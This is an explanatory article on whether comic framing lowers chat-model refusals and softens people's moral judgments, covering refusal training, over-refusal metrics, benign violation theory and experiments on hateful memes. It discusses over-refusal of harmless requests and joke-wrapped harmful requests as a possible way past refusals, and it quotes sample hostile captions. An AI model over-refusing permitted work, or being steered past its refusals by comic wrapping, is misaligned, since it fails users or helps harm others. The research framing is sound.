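# Jokes, satire and irony: their effect on AI refusals and on people's moral judgment

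## What comic framing is and the two effects claimed for it

Comic framing means presenting content or a request as a joke, satire or irony instead of stating it plainly. Psychologists have long asked whether an insult seems less wrong when the person making it is joking. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether comic framing affects refusals by chat models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a model may not refuse a request framed as comedy, even if it would refuse the same request in plain words.

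### Kinds of humor

Humor is the broadest term. *Humorous hate speech on social media* (Schmid, 2023) adopts a definition that covers anything that amuses people or is meant to, so a joke that nobody finds funny is still humor.

A joke, in the narrow sense, has a set-up that creates an expectation and a punch line that breaks it. In "I love cats. They taste a lot like chicken," the first sentence leads the listener to think of affection, and the second switches to appetite. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, where John Morreall describes the incongruity theory. This theory, now the dominant one, traces amusement to broken expectations. A broken expectation can also produce fear or disgust, so amusement must require something more. One proposal is that people laugh at a benign violation, something they see as wrong or threatening and, at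 the same time, as acceptable.

Irony means saying something other than what one means, often the opposite, and expecting the listener to notice. A person stuck in a long line who says "My, how time flies" is being ironic. If the same person watches the cashier struggle to count change and says "I guess they've got Einstein working up there", the remark is sarcastic. Merrill Perlman, who gives both examples in the Columbia Journalism Review language column *How to tell if you’re using ‘irony’ or ‘sarcasm’* (2014), writes that irony is mostly a comment on a situation, while sarcasm is meant to wound someone. The two overlap, since most sarcasm is also ironic.

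Scholars disagree about whether the genre of satire can be defined. In *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)* (2018), the philosopher Dieter Declercq proposes that satire has two purposes, to critique and to entertain, and that neither merely serves the other. Critique here means committed moral opposition to a target, backed by some analysis of what is socially wrong with it. When the comedian John Oliver attacked FIFA, the governing body of world football, he predicted that a remote stadium built for the 2014 World Cup would become "the world's most expensive bird toilet". The joke is satire because it supports an argument about who pays for the tournament and who profits. Puns on the name of FIFA's president would not qualify. Under Declercq's definition, satire need not be funny (he counts Orwell's *1984*) or morally good (he counts *Die Brennessel*, an antisemitic Nazi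 magazine).

Disparagement humor belittles a person or social group. Jokes, satirical sketches and sarcastic remarks can all do this. A mild example is the old joke about a Polish astronaut who announces a flight to the sun and, when a reporter asks about the heat, explains that he will go at night. The psychologist Thomas Ford wrote in The Conversation in 2016 that such humor conveys a hostile or prejudiced message along with a conflicting one, that the hostility does not count because it is only a joke.

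### Content and frame

Ford's two messages correspond to the distinction between content and frame. The content of a message is what it states, depicts or asks for, and its frame is the set of signals that show the audience how to take that content. Schmid draws a version of this distinction between hate cues, such as a demeaning stereotype, and humor cues, which signal that a message should be taken as a joke.

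Her example is the sentence "Women have no rights", which is plainly hostile. Adding "women have two sides, one left, and another left, because" before it makes it a pun. The hostile sentence is unchanged, but the reader is now invited to laugh at it.

In conversation, people convey the comic frame mostly without words. Morreall points out that people who joke keep their ordinary vocabulary and grammar but break the usual rules of conversation by exaggerating, saying things they believe are false, or being ambiguous on purpose. Written down, their sentences can look like sincere assertions. Listeners can tell they are joking from play signals, especially a smile or a laugh, much as chimpanzees show a relaxed open mouth while wrestling to signal that they aren't fighting. Typed messages lack these signals and tone of voice, so a chat model has to infer the frame from the words and any context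 that comes with them.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts out as a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. At that stage, nothing in particular makes it decline harmful requests. Developers then train it to refuse them in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on prompts paired with good responses, which for harmful prompts are refusals. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own responses and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely.

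OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent that the prompt seemed to show. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why this approach is brittle, using two prompts that ask for the same technical information, one worded neutrally and the other more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutral prompt and refused the other. Neither prompt was comic, but the example shows that wording alone can change whether a model answers or refuses.

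Their alternative puts the weight on the output. Each response $i$ to a safety-related prompt gets a safety score $s_i$ and a helpfulness score $h_i$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A response with seriously unsafe content has $s_i = 0$ and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A safe response receives more reward if it does what the user wanted or, where that is not allowed, offers a useful alternative. In principle, framing a dangerous request as a joke should work less well on a model trained this way, because dangerous information in the answer is penalized the same way whatever the tone of the question. But the model still has to recognize from the prompt what a full answer would contain.

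Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, offer a compact way to think about that reading. They treat a prompt $x$ as carrying two signals,

$$\phi(x) = \phi_{\text{sem}}(x) + \phi_{\text{surf}}(x)$$

where the first term is what the user means and the second is the surface wording. (They intend the sum as a conceptual aid and do not suggest that a network stores the two separately.) A well-trained model would respond to meaning. A model that leans on wording makes errors in both directions: it may miss harm in innocent-sounding words, and it may see harm where there is only an alarming verb. "Where can I shoot a good photo?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" are Kim and Kim's examples of the second error. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program.

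Declining a harmless request of this sort is called over-refusal. The refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model declines to fulfil. For a model $M$ and a set of requests $X$,

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} D(M(x))$$

where $D$ equals 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 if it is not. The number means nothing until one knows what is in $X$. On a set of harmful requests a high rate is good. On a set of harmless ones the same formula gives the over-refusal rate, which is how *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses it, and there a high rate is a fault. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first set and as badly as possible on the second, so developers need both. In the system card (the document published with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, of September 2026, Anthropic reported that the model seldom turned down harmless requests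 on sensitive topics, yet handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

For the detector $D$, *Dialectics of Alignment* compares the opening of each response with a list of stock refusal phrases and counts a close match as a refusal, whatever comes after it. Kim and Kim have another language model judge whether the response really complied. The two methods could disagree sharply when a model declines a harmful request with a harmless joke instead of a standard refusal sentence. A phrase-matching detector would probably miss the refusal and record compliance.

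### The two claims

The two effects can be defined by comparing the same harmful content $c$ in a plain frame and a comic frame. For each frame $f$, $r(c, f)$ is the probability that a model refuses a request for $c$, and $s(c, f)$ is how severely people judge $c$ on average.

The refusal claim is that a model refuses the same harmful requests less often, on average, when they are framed comically than when they are stated plainly.

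The judgment claim is that people, on average, judge the same harmful content less severely when it is comic, so $s(c, \text{comic})$ is lower than $s(c, \text{plain})$. "Severity" can refer to different ratings, such as how hostile, offensive or morally wrong a remark is, and comic framing may affect one without affecting the others.

Neither claim implies the other. A model might refuse less often because comic wording differs from the harmful prompts in its training data, without anything resembling a person's amusement. And a person might forgive a cruel joke that a model, trained on many cruel jokes, declines to write.

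Both claims compare two versions of the same $c$, and a joke tends to alter $c$. Consider the natural experiment on the judgment claim, which sets an ethnic joke beside a plain ethnic insult. Philosophers dispute whether these have the same content at all. Michael Philips, in a 1984 essay on racist humor, classified Polish jokes as racist, and Morreall objects that he and others treat stereotype jokes as if they were sincere assertions. Enjoying the astronaut joke, Morreall argues, no more requires a belief that Poles are stupid than a belief that Poland has a space program. If Morreall is right, someone who judges the joke more mildly than the insult may only be reading correctly, since the joke asserts less. If the joke does carry the insult's claim, the leniency looks more like a mistake. The ratings would be identical in the two cases. (Morreall does not conclude that such jokes are harmless.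 They keep stereotypes in circulation, which matters where the stereotypes prop up an injustice.)

Irony raises a different difficulty, because an ironic remark has two plausible serious versions. The serious version of "My, how time flies" could be the same words said in earnest, which reverses the meaning, or "This line is very slow", which keeps the meaning but changes the wording. A researcher who studies hostile irony has to choose between them, and the choice may determine the result. Even Schmid's pun, which leaves the hostile sentence intact, changes the content slightly, because after the preface "rights" means both legal entitlements and right-hand sides.

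The test can be stricter for requests to a chat model, because researchers can check what help a full answer would give the user. A model that writes a comic sketch about an inept burglar has not been tricked into giving burglary instructions. The comparison is fair only if complying with the plain or the comic version would give the user the same harmful help. To judge this, researchers can use the standard that Yuan and colleagues describe in OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing, which is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A careful experiment also needs a third version of each request that is serious but as long and unusual as the comic one. Otherwise, a fall in refusals might be due to elaborate rewording in general rather than comedy.

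### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Discussions of harmful humor tend to run together four situations in which the harm sits in different places.

In the simplest kind of comic framing, someone asks for dangerous information and puts a joke around the request. The information would be just as dangerous without the joke, so this is the clearest test of the claim that comic framing affects AI refusals. It has little to do with the claim about people's moral judgment, since nobody has been insulted and the humor is incidental to the request.

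A demeaning joke cannot be taken apart in this way, because the insult is the material of the joke. Such jokes are the main test of the claim about moral judgment. They also bear on the claim about refusals when a user asks a model to write one, but the right answer is less obvious than with dangerous information. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rules for model behavior, illustrates the difference. A hard rule that no user can override forbids help with making a bomb. A user who asks to be roasted (insulted for fun) should generally get the roast, even though the model avoids abuse by default. The comic frame properly changes the answer here because the target asked for the insult. A group that a user wants mocked has not asked for it, so the roast is a poor precedent for jokes about other people.

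Satire often attacks a wrong by imitating it. The American sitcom *All in the Family* gave its central character, Archie Bunker, bigoted opinions to ridicule bigotry. His lines are hostile on their own, but the show's makers intended Bunker as the target. A viewer who judges the show more mildly than the bare lines is responding to a real difference in meaning, so this leniency does not support the judgment claim. For chat models, most satire of this kind belongs in the harmless set, where declining to help counts as over-refusal. But audiences do not always take satire as intended. Ford recounts that while the comedian Dave Chappelle was taping a sketch meant to mock racial stereotypes, a white man on the set laughed in a way that Chappelle took as laughing at him.

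The last case is a sincere insult phrased so that its author can disown it as irony if anyone objects. Schmid notes that the gap between literal and intended meaning makes this possible. The word "satire" can serve the same purpose, and Declercq calls it a fig leaf for malicious shock humor. He cites the comedian Frankie Boyle's jokes about a disabled child, which the broadcaster Channel 4 defended as satirical comment on people in the public eye. This case is central to the judgment claim because the hostility is as real as in a plain insult, and the only question is whether the comic form makes people more willing to accept it. It is also the hardest to study. The same sentence may come from a satirist who despises the view or from someone who holds it, and an experimenter who shows participants only the sentence has not established which of the two they are judging.

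## How a violation can seem funny and harmless at once

Benign violation theory proposes that people laugh at things that seem wrong and acceptable at the same time. If so, anyone who laughs at a cruel joke has found the cruelty acceptable in some way, which might explain why jokes would soften moral judgment. But whether people who laugh also judge the cruelty more leniently depends on what "acceptable" means here and on what makes the cruelty seem acceptable.

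### The three conditions

A. Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, built on an earlier proposal by T. C. Veatch and turned it into a hypothesis they could test. They name three conditions that are each necessary for humor and together sufficient. A person must see a situation as a violation, must see it as benign, and must do both at once. For a person $p$ and a situation $x$,

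$$\text{funny}_p(x) \iff V_p(x) \wedge B_p(x)$$

where $V$ is the appraisal of $x$ as a violation, $B$ is the appraisal of it as benign, and $p$ holds both in mind together. The subscript is there because two people can appraise the same joke differently.

A violation is anything that threatens a person's sense of how the world ought to be. McGraw and Warren think the earliest funny violations were mock attacks, such as tickling and play fighting, which make other primates laugh too. Later, people probably began to laugh at slapstick, misused words, bad manners and immoral acts as well.

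Tickling shows why both conditions matter. McGraw, Warren and colleagues (2012) point out in *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?* that people laugh when someone they trust tickles them. They don't laugh when a threatening stranger does it, because the attack no longer seems benign, or when they tickle themselves, because there is no attack.

### How a violation becomes benign

McGraw and Warren tested the theory on immoral acts, which psychologists had mostly linked to disgust. They gave 66 people on a university campus four short stories, each in an immoral and an innocent version. In one, a father tells his son to do whatever he wishes with the father's ashes. The son snorts them in the immoral version and buries them in the innocent one. On average, 69% of readers called the immoral behavior wrong and 44% said it made them laugh. For the innocent versions, the figures were 2% and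 5%.

Only 27% of readers laughed at behavior they also called wrong. The story that drew the most laughter was about a pork company hiring a rabbi as its spokesperson, which just 21% thought was wrong. So people can laugh at something that counts as a violation under the theory without thinking it is wrong.

In a follow-up, 73 people read one version of the ashes story while a research assistant, who did not know which version they had, watched their faces. Of those who read about snorting, 32% smiled or laughed, compared with 8% of those who read about burial. Afterward, they said whether they could see the behavior as wrong and whether they could see it as okay. Of those who could see it both ways, 44% had smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the rest.

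McGraw and Warren propose three routes by which a violation can come to seem benign, and they ran an experiment on each.

A violation can seem harmless in one way when another norm permits it. In one study, 36 students read about a man who has sexual contact with his pet kitten. In one version the kitten purrs, so the man breaks a sexual norm but not the norm against causing harm. In the other it whines, and he breaks both. The purring version amused 61% of its 18 readers and the whining version 28% of its 18, a difference of six people.

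A violation can also seem harmless to people who are only weakly committed to the norm it breaks. In one experiment, people read about a church that raffled off a Hummer (a large SUV) to attract members. People who never attend church should mind this less than churchgoers, and they were more often amused, 92% against 62%, though about two thirds of each group felt disgust. This is the weakest of the experiments. Researchers can't assign people to be churchgoers, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The raffle also amused 56% of readers when a credit union ran it, which was not reliably lower than the 72% for the church. McGraw and Warren suspect that some readers were laughing at the name of the car, which is also sexual slang.

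The last route is psychological distance, the feeling that something is imaginary or far away in time, space or social relation. In one experiment, students plotted two points on graph paper, either far apart or close together, and then read about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. The story amused 73% of those who had plotted the points far apart and 39% of those who had plotted them close together.

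That result depends on a doubtful method. McGraw and Warren took the plotting task from earlier work in which it had seemed to change how close people felt to their families. In *Priming of Social Distance?*, Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012) repeated that work with the same coordinates and kept the experimenter out of the room. Students who had plotted distant points rated their bonds to family and hometown at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, and those who had plotted near points rated them at 5.39. A second replication, on estimates of calories in food, also found no effect. Pashler and colleagues did not retest amusement. In *So Close to a Deal*, a later study of economic decisions, the researchers avoided the plotting task because of these doubts, though they also cited a contrary view. Other methods provide better evidence for the effect of distance.

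### A stubbed toe and a car accident

McGraw and colleagues argue that the comedians' saying "comedy is tragedy plus time" is true only of severe violations. Distance, including distance in time, makes a violation less threatening. A severe violation can still be threatening enough to be funny from a distance, but a mild one may lose all its threat and stop being funny.

They give no formula, but a toy calculation shows the logic. Suppose the threat $T$ that a person feels is the severity $S$ of an event divided by its distance $D$:

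$$T = \frac{S}{D}$$

Suppose also that an event is funny only when $T$ is between 1 and 5. The person notices no violation when $T$ is below 1, and the violation is too threatening to seem benign when $T$ is above 5. Suppose a stubbed toe has a severity of 2 and a car accident has a severity of 20, and that yesterday is at distance 1 and five years ago is at distance 10.

| Event | Severity | Distance | Threat | Prediction |
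|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubbed toe yesterday | 2 | 1 | 2 | Funny |
| Stubbed toe five years ago | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Too trivial to be funny |
| Car accident yesterday | 20 | 1 | 20 | Too threatening to be funny |
| Car accident five years ago | 20 | 10 | 2 | Funny |

The numbers are invented, but any similar ones give the same pattern. After five years, the car accident falls within the funny range and the stubbed toe no longer does.

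McGraw and colleagues asked 87 students which event in each of these two pairs they would more likely find humorous. For the car accident, 99% chose the one from five years ago, but for the stubbed toe, only 18% did. The students had to choose one event from each pair, so their answers don't show that any of them thought an old car accident was funny.

In another experiment in the same paper, participants rated how funny they found an online exchange in which a young woman discovers that the text messages she has been sending to a relief fund cost her real money. When she had lost $1,880, they found it funnier if they imagined her as a stranger (2.65 on a scale from 0 to 5) than as a close friend (2.18). When she had lost $50, they found it funnier if they imagined her as a friend (2.69) than as a stranger (2.00). The same reversal appeared with photographs that participants believed to be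 real or fake, and with pictures that looked near or far away. In both picture experiments, though, the effect for the gruesome image (a man with his finger protruding from his eye socket) was not statistically significant, falling just short in one and well short in the other. Even when the image looked far away, it scored only 0.90 out of 5, so distance may have made it funnier without making it very funny.

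In *The Rise and Fall of Humor*, McGraw, Williams and Warren (2014) measured reactions to jokes about the destruction caused by Hurricane Sandy. Over 100 days, the jokes became funnier, peaked and then became less funny. The decline doesn't fit the idea that tragedy simply becomes funnier with time. McGraw and colleagues call the peak a sweet spot, when the storm is distant enough to feel safe but still close enough to matter. But jokes about the news also go stale, and boredom would produce much the same decline.

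### Incongruity and superiority

Superiority theories, an older account of humor, explain some of this evidence. They hold that people laugh from a sudden sense of triumph over someone else or over their own past selves, which fits the stranger who loses $1,880 and the car accident five years ago. They do not explain why a friend's $50 mistake is funnier than a stranger's, and they have trouble explaining puns, which have no victim.

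Incongruity theories trace humor to a mismatch with expectations, but "incongruity" is a vague term. In *Differentiating what is humorous from what is not* (2016), Warren and McGraw write that scholars have used it to mean at least four things: surprise, juxtaposition, atypicality and violation. They argue that incongruity in any of these senses is not enough to distinguish funny experiences from unfunny ones. In six studies, benign violation distinguished them better.

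These theories differ on what it means when someone laughs at an ethnic joke. If incongruity is enough, the listener may only have enjoyed the mismatch, and their laugh isn't evidence of what they accept. If superiority explains the laugh, they may have enjoyed the put-down without thinking it harmless. Only benign violation theory requires the listener to find the violation acceptable in some way. Warren, Barsky and McGraw reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that benign violation was the best account, though two of the three had developed that theory.

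### What an amused person has accepted

If the theory is right, a man who laughs at a sexist joke must have found the violation acceptable in some respect, perhaps only because the woman in the joke is fictional. It does not follow that he approves of the sexism or that the joke made him more accepting of it.

The kitten experiment shows that amusement does not require approval. Of the 18 students who read the purring version, 13 called the behavior wrong and 11 were amused, so at least 6 were amused by behavior they called wrong. Ten of the 18 were both amused and disgusted. The share who called the behavior wrong was 72% for both versions, although amusement more than doubled when the kitten purred. But the question was yes-or-no, and a finer scale might have shown that readers thought the whining version was worse.

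McGraw and Warren found that people laugh more at violations that are easier to see as benign. Their experiments could hardly have shown whether a joke makes a violation easier to see as benign, because the stories about ashes, kittens and chickens were not jokes. McGraw and Warren told them in plain prose and varied the facts of the event or the reader's relation to it.

There are at least three possible explanations when a man laughs at a sexist joke and then judges it mildly. He may have thought the content acceptable before he heard the joke. He may have concluded that nobody meant any harm because it was framed as a joke. Or he may have been amused first, which put him in a forgiving mood. The ashes experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because participants reported their interpretations only after they had laughed or not laughed.

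A better experiment would use one insult. Some weeks beforehand, researchers would measure how acceptable each participant finds the claim behind it. They would then randomly give each participant the insult as a plain statement, a funny joke, or a joke with the same playful signals but an unfunny punch line. Participants would say whether the remark was okay in any respect, how wrong it was, and whether they would object if a colleague said it. Half would answer these questions before rating how funny the remark was, and half afterward.

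If the frame creates the benign appraisal, both jokes should seem more okay than the plain insult. If amusement creates it, only the successful joke should. If it comes from attitudes people already hold, all three versions should get similar ratings, and those attitudes should predict who laughs. People who find the joke more okay but just as wrong have not come to approve of it, so the question about wrongness would test for approval. It would be hard to write three versions that convey the same insult. Research on the humor mindset (the non-serious, uncritical way of taking a message that a joke invites) and on moral dilemmas is relevant to the effect of the frame itself.

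The premise is also open to doubt. In the ashes experiment, 13% of the people who could see the behavior in only one way smiled or laughed anyway. Kant and Norman (2019) also note in *You Must Be Joking!* that people sometimes find a joke funny without regarding its norm violation as benign. These people may have found the violation benign in some way they didn't report, but if their laughter is the only evidence of that, no result could disprove the theory.

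### Moral identity and sense of humor

If the appraisal depends partly on the listener, people who care more about morality should find immoral jokes less funny. Psychologists use the term "moral identity" for how important traits such as honesty are to a person's self-image. Experimenters can activate it, or bring it to mind, by having people write about something moral they have done.

Yam, Barnes and colleagues (2019) argued in *Why so Serious?* that morality and a sense of humor are psychologically incompatible. People with an activated moral identity found jokes that contained moral violations less funny than other people did, but the two groups did not differ on jokes without violations. This suggests that "incompatible" is too strong.

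Fan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?*, got more mixed results from Chinese university students. In a survey of 350, those with a stronger moral identity reported more friendly humor (a correlation of 0.34) and slightly less aggressive humor (−0.15). In an experiment with 172, half wrote about a moral act of their own and half about something they had done the day before, then all rated how funny 20 jokes were from 1 to 7. Writing about a moral act made no reliable difference to ratings of the jokes with moral violations, but it made the clean jokes seem funnier, with an average rating of 4.65 compared with 4.00 in the other group.

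The immoral jokes may have been too mild, since a separate group had rated their immorality at only 3.07 out of 7. So Fan and colleagues ran another experiment, varying the victim. Some participants read five immoral jokes about a person they were close to, whom they had named beforehand, and others read the same jokes about "someone".

| Victim of the joke | Funniness after writing about a moral act | Funniness after writing about yesterday |
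|---|---|---|
| A close person | 3.36 | 4.29 |
| "Someone" | 4.45 | 4.59 |

Moral identity made a clear difference only when the victim was close. This fits the theory, since a joke at a friend's expense is harder to see as harmless and harder for a listener thinking about morality to excuse. But the evidence is not strong. The test of whether closeness changed the effect of moral identity was significant for willingness to share the jokes but narrowly missed significance for funniness ($p = 0.077$). Fan and colleagues also dropped 30 of their 202 recruits because of what they wrote, 20 of them from the control group, which could have made the groups less comparable.

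They report that benign judgment explained the effect for close victims. But they measured it with a scale of cavalier humor beliefs, the general conviction that jokes are just jokes and should not be criticized, and participants filled it in after reading the jokes. Reading five nasty jokes about a friend might well make someone agree less with that view, so the lower score could be a result of disliking the jokes rather than the reason for it.

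### Is the theory too elastic?

Critics have long complained that "violation" and "benign" are loose terms. Kant and Norman cite a definition of a benign threat as one that seems "safe, harmless, acceptable, nonserious, or okay". Something can fit one of these words but not another. For example, a theft from a tip jar in a story is safe for the reader but still unacceptable. The difference may not matter much for predicting laughter, but it matters a lot for moral judgment, because only some of these words imply leniency.

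Critics also argue that if harmlessly breaking a rule of language were enough to make a pun funny, ordinary speech would be hilarious, since people break such rules constantly. McGraw and Warren can reply that a pun, unlike a typing error, is correct on a second reading. But that reply covers only violations that seem harmless because another norm permits them. Their theory also says a violation can seem harmless because people care little about the norm it breaks. Most people care little about spelling, so typing errors should be funny too, but they rarely are.

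*Play-mirth theory* (Hatzithomas, 2024) gives other counterexamples. Absurd humor often has no obvious violation, and people enjoy some safe discomforts, such as painfully hot chili, without finding them funny. Hatzithomas proposes instead that people are amused when something suddenly seems less serious and this suits what they want at the time. To compare the theories, he asked 104 Greek students to recall one joke that had worked and one that had failed. Of the successful jokes, 43.3% qualified as benign violations, compared with 4.8% of the failed ones. His own two conditions held for 96.2% of the successful jokes and 1.0% of the failed ones.

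The comparison is weaker evidence against the benign violation theory than it seems. To count as a benign violation, a joke had to score high on items such as seeing the remark "as both wrong and not wrong", and people remembering a good joke may not think of it in those terms. The rival theory also had an easier test. One of its two conditions, that the joke was consistent with what the listener wanted, sorted the jokes exactly as well alone as both conditions did together, and asking about it is close to asking whether the joke was well received. Even so, more than half of the successful jokes did not score as benign violations, which is a problem for a theory in which humor requires one.

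Benign violation theory can be accused of stretching to fit any joke. The best defense is that it has made a risky prediction. It predicted that small mishaps become less funny with distance, which ordinary wisdom about comedy doesn't suggest, and McGraw and colleagues found that they do.

### Power between the joker and the listener

In most of these experiments, participants respond individually to a story. Kant and Norman point out that a joke usually has a teller and a listener, who may differ in how distant they feel from the joke and from each other. They argue that powerful people feel more distant from their subordinates than their subordinates feel from them, and pay less attention to how their subordinates feel. A manager can therefore sincerely believe that teasing is harmless when an employee experiences it as an attack.

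The toy calculation shows how this could happen. If a joke has severity 8, the manager, at distance 4, feels a threat of 2 and laughs, while the employee, at distance 1, feels a threat of 8 and does not. If the employee then tries a joke of severity 3, the employee finds it funny, but the manager feels a threat of only 0.75 and finds it bland.

Kant and Norman present no new data, but they describe a survey that fits their argument. Respondents were more likely to regard a sexist or sexual joke as harassment when it came from a manager than from a coworker. A manager can also punish an employee who objects, which makes the threat more real, so distance may not be the main reason.

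Benign violation theory is consistent with all this, because under the theory the appraisals have always been a particular person's. But "benign" therefore means only that the violation seems benign to whoever is laughing. A joke about a group that neither the teller nor the listener belongs to can seem benign to both of them and still hurt the people it is about.

Kant and Norman also describe an experiment in which participants who were made to feel powerful before judging jokes found them less inappropriate, less offensive and less funny than other participants did. Amusement therefore can't explain their leniency.

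## Whether people judge hostile content more mildly when it is a joke

Much of the direct evidence comes from Schmid and her colleagues in Munich, who have shown people hostile posts with and without humor and asked what they thought of them. People judged the jokes more mildly, but the jokes also differed from the plain posts in what they said, so it is hard to tell how much of the leniency was due to the humor.

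### Laughing first and objecting later

Schmid first interviewed 41 social media users in Germany, all of them White. She showed them seven memes (pictures with captions that people copy and adapt online) and asked them to say aloud whatever came to mind. The memes mocked groups such as women, people of color, overweight people and the unemployed, and people in a pretest had found them both funny and hateful. The interviewees knew the study was about hate speech but not that it was also about humor.

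Viewers disliked most of the memes, but some laughed before they objected. One woman recognized a line from the film *Forrest Gump* and laughed. She was still smirking when she reached the joke about fat people that followed it, then frowned and called it lousy. An 18-year-old called another meme "Very cool!" and then admitted that he had looked only at the picture. Familiar pictures seem to have led people to expect a joke before they took in the message. A few people who did not understand a meme liked it anyway, because it looked like a cartoon and they assumed it must be funny.

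Other interviewees noticed both the humor and the hostility and came to different conclusions. One meme joked about George Floyd, a Black man whom a police officer murdered in Minneapolis in 2020. A 35-year-old man said it was "a masterpiece of humor" if one ignored the content, and that he would share it. A 19-year-old woman knew the format and felt at first that she had to laugh, but seeing Floyd's face stopped her.

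Incongruity theories usually describe a listener who takes a remark seriously and then gets the joke. When people instead laugh first, their leniency may last only until they notice the hostility, and someone who scrolls on after a second may never notice it. The interviews can't establish how common this is, because people who have to talk about a meme probably look at it for longer than they otherwise would.

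### Sexist memes with and without jokes

If people notice the hostility in a joke late, they should take longer to judge it. Schmid tested this on 65 White students at a German university. Each student saw 48 memes about women or gender and pressed a key to classify each one as hostile or not. Sixteen were both hostile and humorous, sixteen were only hostile, and sixteen were only humorous.

On average, students classified 67.3% of the humorous hostile memes as hostile, compared with 84.1% of the non-humorous ones. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.03$). The average student still classified most of the humorous memes as hostile, about 10.8 of 16, compared with about 13.5 of the 16 non-humorous ones.

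The response times did not clearly support late recognition. Students took 6.86 seconds to classify a hostile joke and 6.50 seconds to classify a plain hostile meme, a difference that was not significant. They took longest on the harmless jokes, at 7.06 seconds. Schmid suggests that they were searching these for hostility, and that finding it is quicker than making sure there is none. If so, response time is a poor measure of how many steps a judgment takes. The task may also have prevented the sequence that Schmid saw in the interviews, because students who have to decide whether a meme is hostile look for hostility from the start.

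### Four captions for the same photograph

In *Subtle cues, major shifts*, Schmid, Greipl and Rieger (2026) showed 141 participants, most of them students, two screenshots of a feed from a fictitious social media platform. Participants viewed each screenshot for 20 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, then said what they thought of the feed. The second screenshot contained a post with a photograph of migrants. Each participant saw one of two photographs with one of four kinds of caption, which the researchers wrote in German.

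| Type of post | Caption for one photograph | Caption for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hostility | "All scum!!" | "All waste!!" |
| Fear speech | "We are flooded!!" | "We are overrun!!" |
| Derogatory humor | "Prison Hiking Day!!" | "Wacken 2045!!" |
| Neutral | "Situation at the border!!" | "Picture of the day!!" |

Fear speech presents a group as dangerous. The prison caption implies that the migrants are convicts on an outing, and the other joke apparently compares them to the crowd at Wacken, a German heavy metal festival.

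Participants then rated the post on several scales from 1 to 5. The neutral post's averages below are calculated from the differences between groups that Schmid and colleagues report.

| Type of post | Hostile | Socially acceptable | Could incite violence | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hostility | 4.50 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 1.05 |
| Fear speech | 3.84 | 2.17 | 4.47 | 1.14 |
| Derogatory humor | 3.16 | 2.11 | 3.31 | 1.47 |
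| Neutral | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Participants rated the joke 1.34 points less hostile than the explicit insult. Even the neutral post scored about 2.5 for hostility, perhaps because people expected an unfriendly message about migrants. The insult scored about 2 points higher than the neutral post, and the joke about 0.7 points higher. Participants thought the joke was no more likely to incite violence than the neutral post.

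Amusement is unlikely to explain this. Participants rated the joke only 1.47 out of 5 for humor, so most did not find it funny, but they still judged it more mildly than the insult. They may have taken the post less seriously because they recognized an attempt at humor. But Schmid and colleagues did not check whether participants noticed the joke. Someone who missed it would have seen a picture of migrants with a puzzling label, which may not seem especially hostile.

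The eye-tracking results were also ambiguous. Participants looked at the humorous caption for 1.35 seconds on average, compared with 0.86 seconds for the explicit insult. Schmid and colleagues argue that derogatory humor is effective at making hostility seem legitimate because it attracts attention without provoking the rejection that an open insult does. But "Wacken 2045!!" is harder to work out than "All scum!!", so participants may have spent some of the extra time puzzling over it. The extra time could also reflect the late recognition that Schmid saw in her interviews, but total viewing time doesn't show what people understood first.

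### What differs besides the joke

In both experiments, the researchers compared a joke with a plain post that had different content. Let $c_1$ be the content of the plain post and $c_2$ the content of the joke. The gap in severity that they measured has two parts:

$$s(c_1, \text{plain}) - s(c_2, \text{comic}) = \underbrace{s(c_1, \text{plain}) - s(c_2, \text{plain})}_{\text{difference in content}} + \underbrace{s(c_2, \text{plain}) - s(c_2, \text{comic})}_{\text{effect of the frame}}$$

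To measure how much joking itself softens people's judgments, researchers would need ratings of the joke's content stated plainly, which neither experiment collected. For the prison caption, the plain version might be "These people are convicts." If people had given that sentence a hostility rating of 3.60, then 0.90 of the 1.34-point gap would have come from the difference between calling people convicts and calling them scum, and only 0.44 from the joke. If they had rated it 4.50, the joke would account for the whole gap.

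The fear speech in the 2026 experiment partly separates the effect of humor from that of indirectness, because it was less explicit than the insult but was not a joke. Participants rated it 0.66 points less hostile than the insult, about half the reduction for derogatory humor, and found it just as socially acceptable as the joke. So people may be more accepting of indirect hostility even when it isn't funny. Participants did rate the joke lower than the fear speech for hostility and for the potential to incite violence. But the two differed in more than humor, because the fear speech caption was about being overrun, which suggests an emergency and could make violence seem more likely.

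In the experiment on sexist memes, Schmid tried to reduce the difference in content between the hostile memes with humor and those without. Coders chose memes for both groups with the same mix of open and implied hostility, and all the memes were of similar length. But the two groups still contained different memes, and hostility of the same type can vary in strength, so a few unusually mild jokes could have produced a gap of fewer than three memes out of sixteen. The students also had only two possible answers, so the experiment could not show whether they thought one hostile meme was worse than another.

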